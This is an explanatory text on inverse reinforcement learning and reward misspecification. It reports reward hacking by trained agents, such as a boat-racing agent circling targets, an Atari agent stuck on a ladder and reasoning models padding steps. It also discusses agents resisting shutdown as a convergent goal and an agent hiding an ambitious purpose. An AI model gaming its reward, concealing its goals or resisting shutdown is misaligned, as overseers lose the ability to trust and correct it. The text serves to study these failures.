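The proof first substitutes this reward into the definition of Q, which gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). For these agents, the value of a state is λ times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q/λ) over all actions. Since the probabilities π(a|s) sum to 1, this value equals v(s). Cao and colleagues then show that no other value function satisfies the equation when the discount factor is below 1.

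The formula gives the reward functions of both animals in the food world. An animal that eats 73 per cent of the time in both states has log probabilities of about −0.31 for eating and −1.31 for resting. If λ = 1 and the observer assumes that v is 0 in both states, these logarithms are the rewards. Adding 1.31 to every reward gives 1 for eating and 0 for resting, which is the food reward.

Suppose the observer assumes that v is 0 in C and 1.11 in E. The reward for eating in C becomes −0.31 − 0.9 × 1.11 = −1.31, and the reward for resting in C is also −1.31. In E, the reward is −0.31 + 1.11 − 0.9 × 1.11 = −0.20 for eating and −1.31 + 1.11 = −0.20 for resting. After adding 1.31 to each reward again, the animal earns 0 in C and 1.11 in E whatever it does, which is a reward for space. This is why a space agent that values each step spent alone at 1.11 makes mistakes exactly as often as the food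 agent.

With n states and k actions, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the observer learns only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in total. This leaves n numbers free, one for each state. The food world has four rewards and two observations, which leaves two free numbers. One free number only adds a constant, while the other shifts the explanation between food and space. With 100 states and 5 actions, 100 of the 500 numbers would remain free, however long the observer watched.

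Cao and colleagues attribute the difficulty to Q, which combines what the agent gets now with what it expects later. Behaviour reveals only the combination, so an observer can't tell how much each part contributes. They argue that many IRL methods, including a popular family based on maximum entropy, implicitly treat the agent as short-sighted, which amounts to assuming that v is the same in every state. In the food world, an observer who assumed this would always infer a reward for food, while one who allowed only state rewards would always infer a reward for space. Each assumption determines the answer here regardless of what the animal does, even though both look like harmless simplifications.

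### How much ambiguity remains

Amin and Singh divide the ambiguity into two kinds. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the zero reward, changes of scale and added constants. No experiment can remove it, and they consider it superficial. *Experimental unidentifiability* remains when an experiment does not distinguish between rewards that would lead to different behaviour elsewhere. The ambiguity between food and space is experimental, since a test with the fence can resolve it.

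In one example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. The agent may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward from a square y and pass through y whenever this does not make the route longer. Both explanations predict the same route from every starting square, but moving the walls can make their predictions differ.

Amin and Singh used simulations to test how serious this is. In their 10 × 10 grid, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The observer knew the agent's full policy in one maze and used Ng and Russell's rule to choose among the reward functions that fit it. Even with the best maze and settings they tried, the largest error in the inferred value of any square was more than 5, half the value of the best square.

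Amin and Singh do not include potential shaping in their list of superficial differences. They consider only rewards that depend on the current state, whereas shaping generally makes the reward depend on the next state as well. They also require two equivalent rewards to agree for every discount factor, but shaping preserves equivalence for only one discount factor at a time.

Skalse and Abate allow rewards to depend on the current state, the action and the next state. They work out what remains ambiguous about the reward under the three models of behaviour that most IRL methods use. In the first, the agent is optimal. In the second, which they call Boltzmann-rational, the agent chooses randomly but favours better actions, and it rates each action as if it would act optimally afterwards. In the third, which Cao and colleagues studied, the agent takes its own future randomness into account.

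For both random models, the behaviour determines the reward up to potential shaping and what Skalse and Abate call *S'-redistribution*. If an action can lead to several outcomes, redistribution raises the reward for some and lowers it for others so the average stays the same. Redistribution also includes any change to the reward for an outcome that never happens, such as resting in E and staying there.

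Many reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. One can choose any new value for each state, then adjust the rewards so that the actions that were already optimal have exactly that value and all other actions have a lower one.

| Model of behaviour | Changes the observer cannot detect | What the observer can recover for the same environment |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any change that keeps the same actions best | The best policies |
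| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |
| Reward plus a bonus for randomness | Shaping and redistribution | The ranking of all policies |

The ranking matters when the best policy is not available. Suppose an animal gains 1 from eating alone and loses 1 from eating in company. Its best policy is to eat at every step, as it is for the food agent. Now suppose both start in C and must either never eat or eat at every second step, always with the rival there. Eating at every second step is worth 5.26 to the food agent and −5.26 to the other animal, while never eating is worth 0 to both. A helper who knew only that each of them always eats could not tell which option to offer.

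An observer can identify even the full set of best policies only if the optimal agent shows all of its best actions. An animal that is indifferent between eating and resting may happen to eat every time, leaving the observer no evidence that resting was just as good.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

Skalse and Abate agree that if several reward functions lead to the same choices, any of them will do, provided that the reward function is learned and used in the same environment and the model of behaviour is right. A robot that took the animal's place in the unfenced food world would eat at every step with either the food reward or the space reward.

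The reply fails when the environment changes. Skalse and Abate prove that, under all three models, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have the wrong best policy in a new environment, even if the rules differ in only one state. They also measure the distance between two reward functions, on a scale from 0 to 1, by how differently the functions rank policies. After any such change, two functions that fit the same behaviour can be the maximum distance apart.

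One example is an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function could give 1 for each of the three outcomes on the right. Another could give −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions have the opposite values on the left and give 0 for moving straight up or down, they agree on the average reward for every action, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the floor were no longer slippery, the first function would give 1 for moving right and the second would give −1, so an agent with the first would go right and an agent with the second would go left.

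The second function looks contrived, and Skalse and Abate's result concerns the worst case. They suggest that an observer could do better by looking for simple rewards, if the true reward is likely to be simple. This would help on the slippery grid, but not in the food world, where "1 for each meal" and "1 for each step alone" are about equally simple.

A change in patience can cause the same problem. The animal that dislikes eating but eats to be alone (−0.5 for a meal, 1 for a step alone) gains −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4 from eating when its discount factor is 0.9. In the unfenced food world, it behaves the same as an animal that earns 0.4 for each meal. If the discount factor falls to 0.4, the gain becomes −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1 and it stops eating, while an animal that likes food keeps eating. Skalse and Abate prove that, as long as actions affect what happens next, any change in the discount factor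 can lead to errors as large as those from a change in the rules.

Cao and colleagues have this kind of prediction in mind when they say that finding some reward that fits is often not enough. They cite the economist Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when government policy changes, so a model fitted to their earlier behaviour may no longer hold. The same problem arises for anyone who tries to help an agent, because help usually changes the agent's situation. In the unfenced food world, no animal ever eats and finds the rival still there, so its behaviour doesn't show how much it would mind. If a helper brings extra food, the rival is still there after every meal.

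## Means mistaken for ends

An inferred reward can capture something the agent wants without capturing why the agent wants it. The animal that eats to be alone does aim to eat, so an observer who says it is after food is correct but misses the reason. An agent seeks a *terminal goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it leads to something else. Behaviour often makes an instrumental goal obvious while revealing little about the goal it serves.

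### What a farmer's work reveals

Suppose a farmer ploughs a field, sows it, pulls up the weeds, sprays against insects and builds a fence against deer. Each step makes an observer more confident that he wants a crop, because together they are most of the work of growing one. But the steps do not show whether he will eat the crop or sell it. He would pull up the weeds in either case, because they do the same harm.

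Bayes' rule makes this precise. Suppose the observer first thinks the farmer is equally likely to be growing food to eat or to sell. If both kinds of farmer are equally likely to weed, the odds stay at 1 to 1 however long the observer watches the weeding. Then suppose the farmer plants the whole field with cabbages. If 60 per cent of farmers who sell their crops would do this, but only 10 per cent of those who eat them, the odds become 6 to 1 in favour of selling, a probability of about 86 per cent.

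The cabbages are informative because they are a specific crop that suits one purpose better than the other. If a government the farmer hates is going to seize the harvest, starving that government of food is probably not his main aim. His smaller steps can also help to reveal his goal, since a refrigerated lorry, for example, is of little use for feeding his family. How he plans is a less reliable clue, but a farmer who works from a ten-year plan probably has larger ambitions than one who copies the neighbours.

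A reward for healthy crops would fit the farmer's work from spring to late summer, just as a reward for reaching the office fitted the commuter's drive. His possible reasons for growing the cabbages would lead to different actions at harvest, when he decides what to do with them.

Goals also do not always form a simple hierarchy. A mining company digs coal to get energy and uses energy to remove the rock above the coal, so each goal is a means to the other. The farmer buys diesel for both his tractor and his lorry, and nobody could say which litre was for growing the crop and which for taking it to market. In such cases, a given step may have no single higher-level goal.

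### Money and other all-purpose goals

An observer learns less from the specific version of a goal an agent pursues when the versions are *fungible*, meaning that one can replace another. Versions can be fungible because they do the same job, like two gold coins of equal weight, or because people can easily turn one into the other, as a generator turns motion into electricity.

For example, a traveller who changes a few hundred dollars into local money at the airport is probably planning small purchases, since a taxi driver may not take dollars. If every driver and shop took every currency, we could infer nothing from her choice of currency. Similarly, if the farmer could swap cabbages for any other food without loss, he could plant only cabbages even if he wanted a varied dinner. His crop would then tell us nothing about what he wanted to eat, and the gap between 60 and 10 per cent would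 close.

Some goals are useful for almost any purpose, so agents with very different ends converge on them. Researchers call these *convergent instrumental goals*, and common examples are money, energy and computing power. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that staying in operation is another, since an agent that is switched off can achieve very little. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". An agent that resists being switched off may therefore want to fetch coffee, cure a disease or do nearly anything else.

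Observers will also see convergent goals more often than their share of possible goals would suggest. If 100 agents each have a different terminal goal, and each spends half its time making money and the other half on a task that no other agent needs, only 1 of their 101 activities is convergent. But an observer who checks a random agent at a random moment will find it making money half the time, and will then be unable to rule out any of the 100 goals.

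Terminal goals can still be detected. Making money is evidence against some goals, such as keeping a vow of poverty, and most agents eventually have to spend their money on something, which is further evidence of what they want. The farmer's goal becomes clear within a year, but an agent with a very ambitious goal might spend decades gathering knowledge and resources that would serve almost any goal. An agent that wanted to hide its purpose could also choose methods that an agent with a harmless purpose would use. It is an open question how far an agent could get towards an arbitrary goal using only such methods, though many ideas and tools that people develop for one purpose turn out to be useful for others.

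### Why Alice chose the vegetables

An AI assistant could make the same mistake as the helper who overfed the animal. Marklund and colleagues imagine one that learns what a woman called Alice likes by watching her choices, and sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she picked them for her health but would rather have had the ice cream, she may even dislike vegetables, and the assistant should look for a healthier ice cream.

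Let r be the reward function that expresses Alice's terminal goals, and let r̂ be the *proxy*, the function that the assistant learns or an engineer writes in place of r. Marklund and colleagues are concerned with *conflation*, an error in which the proxy's reward for a state includes the value of what the state leads to as well as the value of the state itself.

To define conflation exactly, they judge a policy by its average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. The value V of a state is then how much more an agent collects in total by starting there and acting as well as possible than it would by earning the best achievable average at every step. A proxy conflates reward and value if

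c r̂ + k = (1 − w) r + w V

for some positive number c, some number k and some w above 0 and no greater than 1. The numbers c and k only change the units. The weight w is the degree of conflation. At w = 0.1, the proxy is nine parts reward and one part value, and at w = 1 it is pure value. The definition assumes that r and V are not already the same function in different units.

Marklund and colleagues constructed an example in which a machine rewarded for means as if they were ends does the opposite of what a person would do. This conflation might seem harmless, or even useful, because people value the states that lead to what they want, and a machine rewarded for those states might do the job the way a person would.

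### A reward on the way to the goal

The example has three states: the common state, the intermediate state and the goal. In each state the agent can try to move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, so the agent usually has to wait there a long time. Moving from the intermediate state always leads to the goal, and the agent always returns from the goal to the common state, whichever action it chooses. The true reward is 0 in the common state, −1 in the intermediate state and a large number M at the goal.

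If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 100 − 1 = 99 in 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best it can do.

Now suppose a proxy gets everything right except that it gives 5 to the intermediate state instead of −1. Staying in that state then earns 5 per step, while going round the cycle averages only 105/102, or about 1.03, even though the goal still gives 100.

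| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Goes round the cycle | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 5 |

An agent that maximises the proxy goes to the intermediate state and never leaves. It earns −1 per step, the worst result possible in this environment.

The error would also occur with a reward smaller than 5. If the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of p, staying there beats the cycle when p > (p + 100)/102, that is, when p is above about 0.99.

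Only about 2 per cent conflation is enough to produce such a proxy. The intermediate state's value is about 97 higher than the common state's, because an agent that is already there has skipped an average wait of 100 steps, worth 0.97 each. With the common state's value set at 0, a proxy that is 94 per cent reward and 6 per cent value gives the intermediate state 0.94 × (−1) + 0.06 × 97, or about 5.

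The paper's first theorem generalises this. For any minimum degree of conflation w, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy earns −1 per step if M is large enough and ε small enough. In the proof, Marklund and colleagues require M to be above 9/w² and ε below w/3, which for 10 per cent conflation means M above 900 and ε below about 0.033. These limits are stricter than necessary, since the failure already occurs with M = 100 and ε = 0.01.

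### When the error is severe

The same proxy would do no harm if the common state were easier to leave. If the agent succeeded on half its attempts, a cycle would take four steps on average and earn 99/4, or about 25, per step. Staying in the intermediate state would then look best only if the proxy gave it a reward above 33, which would require about 58 per cent conflation instead of 2 per cent.

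Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment sensitive to conflation:

- Some states offer a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their own reward is well below average.

Marklund and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask these patients to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. A proxy learned from therapists' choices might reward the short abstentions. Cured patients stop coming, so the AI therapist that scores best by the proxy would keep asking for one-minute abstentions and never cure anyone. Marklund and colleagues admit that the provider would notice and correct this fault, but the system might then pursue another intermediate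 step instead of a cure.

They apply the same reasoning to shutdown. Suppose people want a system to switch itself off, and it receives its proxy reward for taking steps towards doing so. The system can then get the most reward by staying on and repeating those steps. An observer who saw it stay on might think it was protecting itself to pursue some other goal, when its reward came from preparing to shut down.

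It is less clear how often real environments and proxies are like this. The first theorem covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues leave a general version for future work. They also think their definition is probably too strict for real cases, because a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. But they expect people's anticipation of later rewards to strongly influence what machines learn.

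### How a learner comes to reward the means

That expectation depends on how people choose. In the standard method, which Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person sees two short clips of behaviour and picks the better one. The learner assumes that the person compares the total reward within each clip. But people also consider where a clip ends. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If the robot doesn't reach the treasure in either clip, both clips have a total reward of 0, so the standard method predicts that the person will have no preference. But a person would probably pick the clip in which the robot gets closer.

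Marklund and Van Roy had proposed a different model of choice in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), in which a person scores a clip by adding the rewards along the way to the value of the last state. The second theorem in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* covers the case where people choose this way but the learner uses the standard method. Suppose each comparison is between two single steps from the same starting state. The reward of the starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the difference in value between the two states where the steps end. The learner treats this as a difference in reward. With unlimited data, and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant, so the conflation is complete.

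In the example with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the learner would conclude that the intermediate state is worth about 97 more than the common state, when it is really worth 1 less. According to the third theorem, an agent trained on this proxy gets −1 per step whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.01 when ε = 0.01. The goal is worth pursuing only if M is greater than 1, the penalty for getting there, so this failure occurs in almost every case where there is something to gain.

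The assumption of unlimited data matters less than the assumption about single steps. No real experiment could measure a difference of 97, because the model implies that a person would pick the less valuable state only about once in 10⁴² comparisons, but a much smaller difference is enough to trap the agent. With longer clips, the learner recovers some blend of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues expect severe errors there too, though their third theorem does not cover that case.

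A learner could instead assume that people look ahead, and estimate reward and value separately from the same choices. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that if people choose according to its model, a learner can infer their goals regardless of what people believe about the future. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly, and in their example a small amount of remaining confusion between the two is enough to cause problems.

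### Why potential shaping does no such harm

Potential shaping also adds the value of states to a reward function if those values are used as potentials, but it leaves the best policy unchanged. Conflation rewards the agent for every step it spends in a promising state, while shaping rewards it for reaching the state and takes that reward back when the agent leaves.

In the three-state example, let the potentials be 0 for the common state, 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal. Without discounting, each move adds to the reward the potential of the next state minus that of the current one. Over one cycle the agent gains 97, gains 2 and then loses 99, for a total of 0. Staying in the intermediate state adds 97 − 97 = 0 at every step, so the rewards remain −1 for staying and 0.97 for the cycle. The agent therefore cannot accumulate extra reward from the potentials by repeatedly visiting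 the intermediate state.

With discounting, shaping by the value function produces the *advantage*, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it. The commuter's reshaped reward, which penalised the motorway and gave nothing for arriving, was an example. An agent that learned the exact advantage function and treated it as a reward would still behave correctly. But Marklund and colleagues cite experiments by Knox and colleagues (2024) in which agents did poorly when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

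Engineers have often rewarded progress without this protection. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm described a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances and never arrived. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* gives methods for turning distances and subgoals into potentials. With these, the cyclist would lose as much reward by riding away as it gained by riding back. In a boat-racing game that Amodei and Clark described in 2016, the agent earned rewards for hitting targets along the course. It circled, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the lap.

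Language models that write reward functions make similar mistakes. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, studied small grid tasks such as fetching a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. One of the two most common faults was "reward flooding", which their automatic check detects by looking for agents that collect plenty of extra reward but rarely finish the task. They point out that a bonus at every step can encourage an agent to put off finishing. A one-off bonus avoids this, though it can still change which route the agent prefers. Rewarding the means can still be worth the risk. In one of the key-and-door tasks, agents succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time with no extra rewards and 97.6 per cent with rewards that a language model had written and then revised.

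A similar problem occurs when language models are trained to reason. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) reports that models rewarded for each reasoning step produced nonsensical or unnecessary steps. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports that adding up the rewards for each step led to more "thinking" steps and fewer attempts to solve the problem. These results resemble conflation of means with ends, because reasoning is a means to a correct answer, but a reward model that judges steps poorly could also cause them.

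### The evidence from Atari

Marklund and colleagues take their main experimental evidence from video games. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and a reward model learned from these choices and from recordings of an expert player. In one test, they froze a reward model after a successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. In three games, the new agent's reward from the model rose while its game score collapsed.

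In Montezuma's Revenge, one of these games, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. The agent climbed to the top and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues note that a video of the run shows a high learned reward while the agent is climbing, which suggests conflation. In Private Eye, the agent walked back and forth below a window where a suspect was hiding. It sometimes jumped and missed, as though it earned a reward for nearly catching him. The researchers consider this a separate problem.

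The ladder is weak evidence about how people choose, although it looks just like the intermediate state in the example. In most of the experiments, the annotator was a program that chose clips with more game points. The frozen models had apparently learned from this program, since they came from the best of several runs and only one run per game used human annotators. A program that counts points does not look ahead, so the second theorem cannot explain the ladder. Ibarz and colleagues instead explain that the learned rewards matched the score well over long periods but less well from moment to moment, so an agent could exploit slightly mistimed rewards.

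The runs with human annotators are more relevant. Ibarz and colleagues told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators preferred clips where the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This produced "reward pits", where the agent repeated fruitless behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, and the agent sometimes let the ball drop because the restart gave it an easy hit. Hitting the ball is a means to scoring, so this resembles the error Marklund and colleagues describe. In Beamrider, however, human feedback worked better than the program's feedback, probably because the annotators were rewarding useful steps.

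Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When annotators kept judging new clips during training, they could mark down an agent that was stuck.

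## Beliefs and planning errors as rival explanations

In the food world, the observer could assume that the animal planned well and knew what its actions would do. Real animals and people make mistakes, and allowing for mistakes gives the observer more ways to explain the same behaviour. An animal that eats at every step may want to be alone, or it may want company and wrongly believe that eating attracts others.

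An observer who knows nothing about how well an agent plans cannot learn anything about its reward function from behaviour alone, as Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

### Any reward function fits some planner

Mindermann and Armstrong describe an agent as a pair (p, R), where p is its planner and R is its reward function, with every reward between −1 and 1. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into the observed policy π:

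p(R) = π

They assume the observer already knows the whole policy and all the rules of the environment, so watching the agent longer in that environment would reveal nothing new.

They first prove that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π when given R. One such planner returns π whatever reward function it receives. The policy "always eat" is therefore compatible with a reward for food, for fasting or for company. Conversely, for any planner that can produce π, at least one reward function makes it do so. Behaviour therefore limits which planners can be paired with which reward functions, but it does not rule out any reward function.

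Three of the pairs that fit any policy are especially simple:

| Planner | Reward function | The animal that always eats |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for any other | Likes eating and plans perfectly |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the observed action in each state, 0 for any other | Hates eating and always makes the worst choice |
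| Returns the observed policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Wants nothing and eats anyway |

The planner in the top row looks only one step ahead, but it is perfect for this reward function because repeating the observed behaviour earns the maximum of 1 at every step. In the food world, this function is the same as the food reward, so we cannot tell from its form whether it describes a motive or, like the bottle cap's reward function, only restates the behaviour. The restatement is easier to recognise for the commuter, who would earn 1 for turning onto the coast road, 1 for driving on at the halfway point, and nothing for reaching the office.

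Acting on an inferred reward is risky if any reward function could be the true one. *Regret*, the usual measure of the damage, is the difference between the reward the best policy would get and the reward the chosen policy gets. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that, for every policy, there is some reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an earlier version of their paper, prove this by comparing a reward function R with its negative, −R. A policy's reward under −R is the negative of its reward under R, so its regrets under the two functions add up to a fixed total. At least one of the regrets must therefore be at least half that total. Suppose a helper must give an animal one of two things, one worth 1 to it and the other −1. A wrong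 guess produces a regret of 2. Tossing a coin produces an average regret of 1, whichever thing the animal prefers, and no other method can guarantee a lower average.

### Why more environments do not help

The fence test distinguished food from space because the observer knew that the animal planned well. If the planner is unknown, every explanation has a mirror image that no test of this kind can rule out. To construct it, reverse the reward function to −R, and replace the planner with one, written −p, that treats every reward function as the original planner would treat its opposite. The two reversals cancel out:

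(−p)(−R) = p(R)

This holds in every environment, so even an observer who knew what the agent would do in all of them could not tell the two explanations apart.

A false belief can mislead the observer in a similar way, even if the agent plans perfectly. Suppose an animal receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends with the rival, but has the rules backwards, believing that eating attracts the rival and resting drives it away. If the effort of each meal subtracts 0.1 from the animal's reward, it calculates that eating beats resting by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, the same margin the space agent calculates. Behind the fence, it can see that no rival will come, so it stops eating, as the space agent does. An observer who assumed that the animal's beliefs were true would conclude from both tests that it wanted to be alone.

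A real animal would probably notice that it always ended up alone after eating and would change its mind. Observers can often rely on agents to correct mistakes that have quick and obvious results, but have less reason to when an agent rarely finds out whether it was right.

### Why simplicity may not help

Mindermann and Armstrong argue that the usual scientific preference for simpler explanations does not solve the problem of having too many, even though an animal that hates food but always makes the worst choice seems needlessly complicated. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. A common way to turn lengths into probabilities is to halve the probability for each extra bit, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer starts out about a million times less likely.

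Their argument begins with the shortest program that describes a planner and reward function that fit the behaviour. One more instruction, which applies the planner to the reward function, gives the policy. A few more lines define a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and a planner that picks the highest immediate reward. The three simple pairs are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair. The mirror image of any pair needs little more than two extra minus signs, so it is about as simple as the original.

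Mindermann and Armstrong then argue that a realistic account of a person is longer, because it has to specify how large each of the person's mistakes is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect for each person and explain why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The simple pairs need none of these numbers. In the top row of the table, for instance, the agent never makes a mistake.

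The numbers cannot be inferred from behaviour alone either, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. A 1984 study by Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky reported in 1974 that people disagreed about which choice was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

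Mindermann and Armstrong present this part of the case as a conjecture. To prove it, they would need an exact definition of a reasonable account of a person, and they point out that such a definition would probably solve the original problem.

### Ways to exclude the absurd explanations

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so a critic could say that Mindermann and Armstrong use the wrong notion of simplicity. They acknowledge that their result fails in some languages. It fails, for example, in a language where the single character 0 stands for the true pair, but designing that language requires already knowing the true pair. A language with short words for "want", "believe" and "plan" would be less contrived, but choosing it means assuming that these words describe agents well.

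Two explanations that are "about as simple" can still differ enough in length to help tell them apart. If the mirror image took 10 more bits to describe, it would start out about 1,000 times less likely than the original. But the false explanation may not be the longer one, because a program that picks the lowest score need not be longer than one that picks the highest.

Knowledge of how agents are built gives a stronger reply, because the theorem concerns only behaviour. The competing pairs describe different processes inside the agent. If an animal's brain compares the likely results of eating and resting, for example, a planner that ignores rewards describes it poorly. This reply assumes that someone can examine the mechanism and recognise which part represents the goal. That can be difficult even with full access, since the same circuit may be described as seeking high rewards or as avoiding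 high penalties.

A related idea is that apparent errors are the best use of limited thinking power in the environment where a species evolved. If so, we could work out from evolution which planners to expect. Mindermann and Armstrong think this would be extremely difficult in practice. It also requires people's goals to be roughly what evolution selects for, an assumption they consider certainly false.

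Mindermann and Armstrong propose adding *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Observation alone cannot establish these beliefs. They argue that we must already share some of them, because we routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and our judgements often agree.

Suppose we make the modest assumption that agents get better results, by their own standards, than they would by acting at random. This excludes the animal that always makes the worst choice, the animal that wants nothing and the animal that has the rules backwards. But the assumption can't hold for every piece of behaviour, because it would also exclude some ordinary mistakes, such as walking to a shop that has closed. It also doesn't help us tell the food agent from the space agent.

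A stronger assumption is that the agent uses one of a short list of planners. In work that Armstrong and Mindermann discuss, Evans and colleagues simulated agents choosing between vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle shops. Some agents were rational apart from random noise. Others could be diverted by a nearby doughnut shop, and these either failed to expect the diversion or planned around it. Each of these three kinds of agent either knew which restaurants were open or was unsure, which made six planners in all.

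The method inferred the planner and some of the rewards reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann do not find this surprising, because the list contained no perverse planners. Even so, some results left more than one explanation open, such as "either the choices are very noisy or the agent does not foresee temptation". The data narrowed down the combinations of planner and reward, but did not identify the reward independently of the planner.

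The theorem shows that observers need some assumption about planners, but not that every assumption is equally doubtful. No designer of an assistant would seriously assume that its user always makes the worst possible choice. In practice, the difficulty comes from ordinary beliefs and biases that the designer has left out.

### A closed café and a late paper

A model of behaviour is *misspecified* if none of the explanations it allows is the true one. In an essay on this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks from home to a café that has already closed. A method that assumes people know everything relevant would assume she knew the café was closed, so it could not conclude that she wanted a drink. It might conclude instead that she wanted a walk. An assistant that relied on this inference might suggest a longer route instead of telling her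 that the café was closed.

The observer can also be wrong about what the agent is able to do. If a method assumes that a person could have taken an action when she could not, it may infer that she strongly prefers to avoid it.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated a biased choice in which a woman has nine days to write a paper. Writing is tedious and finishing later is slightly worse, so a rational person would write the paper on the first day or not at all. If she waits, a method that assumes rationality infers that the paper is worth less to her than the effort of writing it.

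But people often put off things they care about. One explanation is *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward x that is t days away counts as x/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. Value then falls steeply over the first day and more slowly afterwards. Suppose someone with k = 1 has a paper to write. Writing costs her 1, and the finished paper brings 2.4 the next day. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.4/2 = 0.2 to her. Writing tomorrow seems to be worth −1/2 + 2.4/3 = 0.3, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every day until the deadline, when she writes the paper because 0.2 is better than the 0 she would get otherwise. She would still wait until the deadline if each day of delay carried a small penalty.

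In the simulation, one method allowed only for rational choice and random noise. After six days, it gave a very high probability that the woman did not care about the paper. When she finished the paper on the last day, the method attributed her earlier choices to noise, and its estimate returned almost to its starting value. A method that also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never gave a high probability that she did not care.

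Long-term goals are especially easy to miss. If someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100, a model in which she enjoys the work predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her real goal could do worse if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues it. Steinhardt and Evans accept that details of the work might reveal its purpose, since someone who enjoyed studying might study differently from someone preparing for an exam. But they warn that a model closer to the real mechanism does not always predict better, as in language modelling, where simple models of word sequences had outperformed models based on grammatical structure.

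### An assistant that offers doughnuts

Help based on a misspecified model can be harmful. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2* (Peysakhovich, 2018) describes a simulated dieter with two reward functions. A fast, automatic system assigns 1 to a doughnut and 0 to a kale smoothie, while a slower, deliberate system assigns −1 to the doughnut and 1 to the smoothie. The deliberate system makes the final choice, but overriding the automatic system takes effort equal to ψ times the automatic reward that the choice gives up.

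If the dieter is going to eat the snack immediately, the kale is worth 1 − ψ to her and the doughnut is worth −1. She chooses the kale only if ψ is no more than 2. Delay makes self-control easier, because the automatic system discounts later rewards more heavily. The simulation used ψ = 5 and discount factors of 0.6 for the automatic system and 0.99 for the deliberate one. For a snack t steps away, she chooses the kale if

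2 × 0.99ᵗ ≥ 5 × 0.6ᵗ

With no delay, the left side is 2 and the right side is 5, so she takes the doughnut. With a delay of two steps, the left side is 1.96 and the right side is 1.8, so she commits to the kale.

Peysakhovich placed the dieter on a grid with one doughnut and one kale smoothie. She took a detour around the doughnut to reach the kale when she started from a corner, but ate the doughnut if she started close to it. A standard IRL method, given 50 noisy walks and the true discount factors, inferred that she liked doughnuts, because a rational agent would have no other reason to eat one. An assistant that used this result to choose between giving her a doughnut and giving her nothing would give her the doughnut, which is worth −1 under her deliberate reward function, while nothing is worth 0.

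Methods that allowed for two systems inferred the correct preferences if they had the right details. One detail was whether the automatic system's forecast takes account of later self-control. When the dieter's forecast did this but the method assumed it did not, the method was as wrong as the one that assumed a rational dieter. With the opposite mismatch, it still ranked the preferences correctly. Knowing that people have two systems is therefore not enough to infer their preferences. Peysakhovich says it is an open question which version fits people better.

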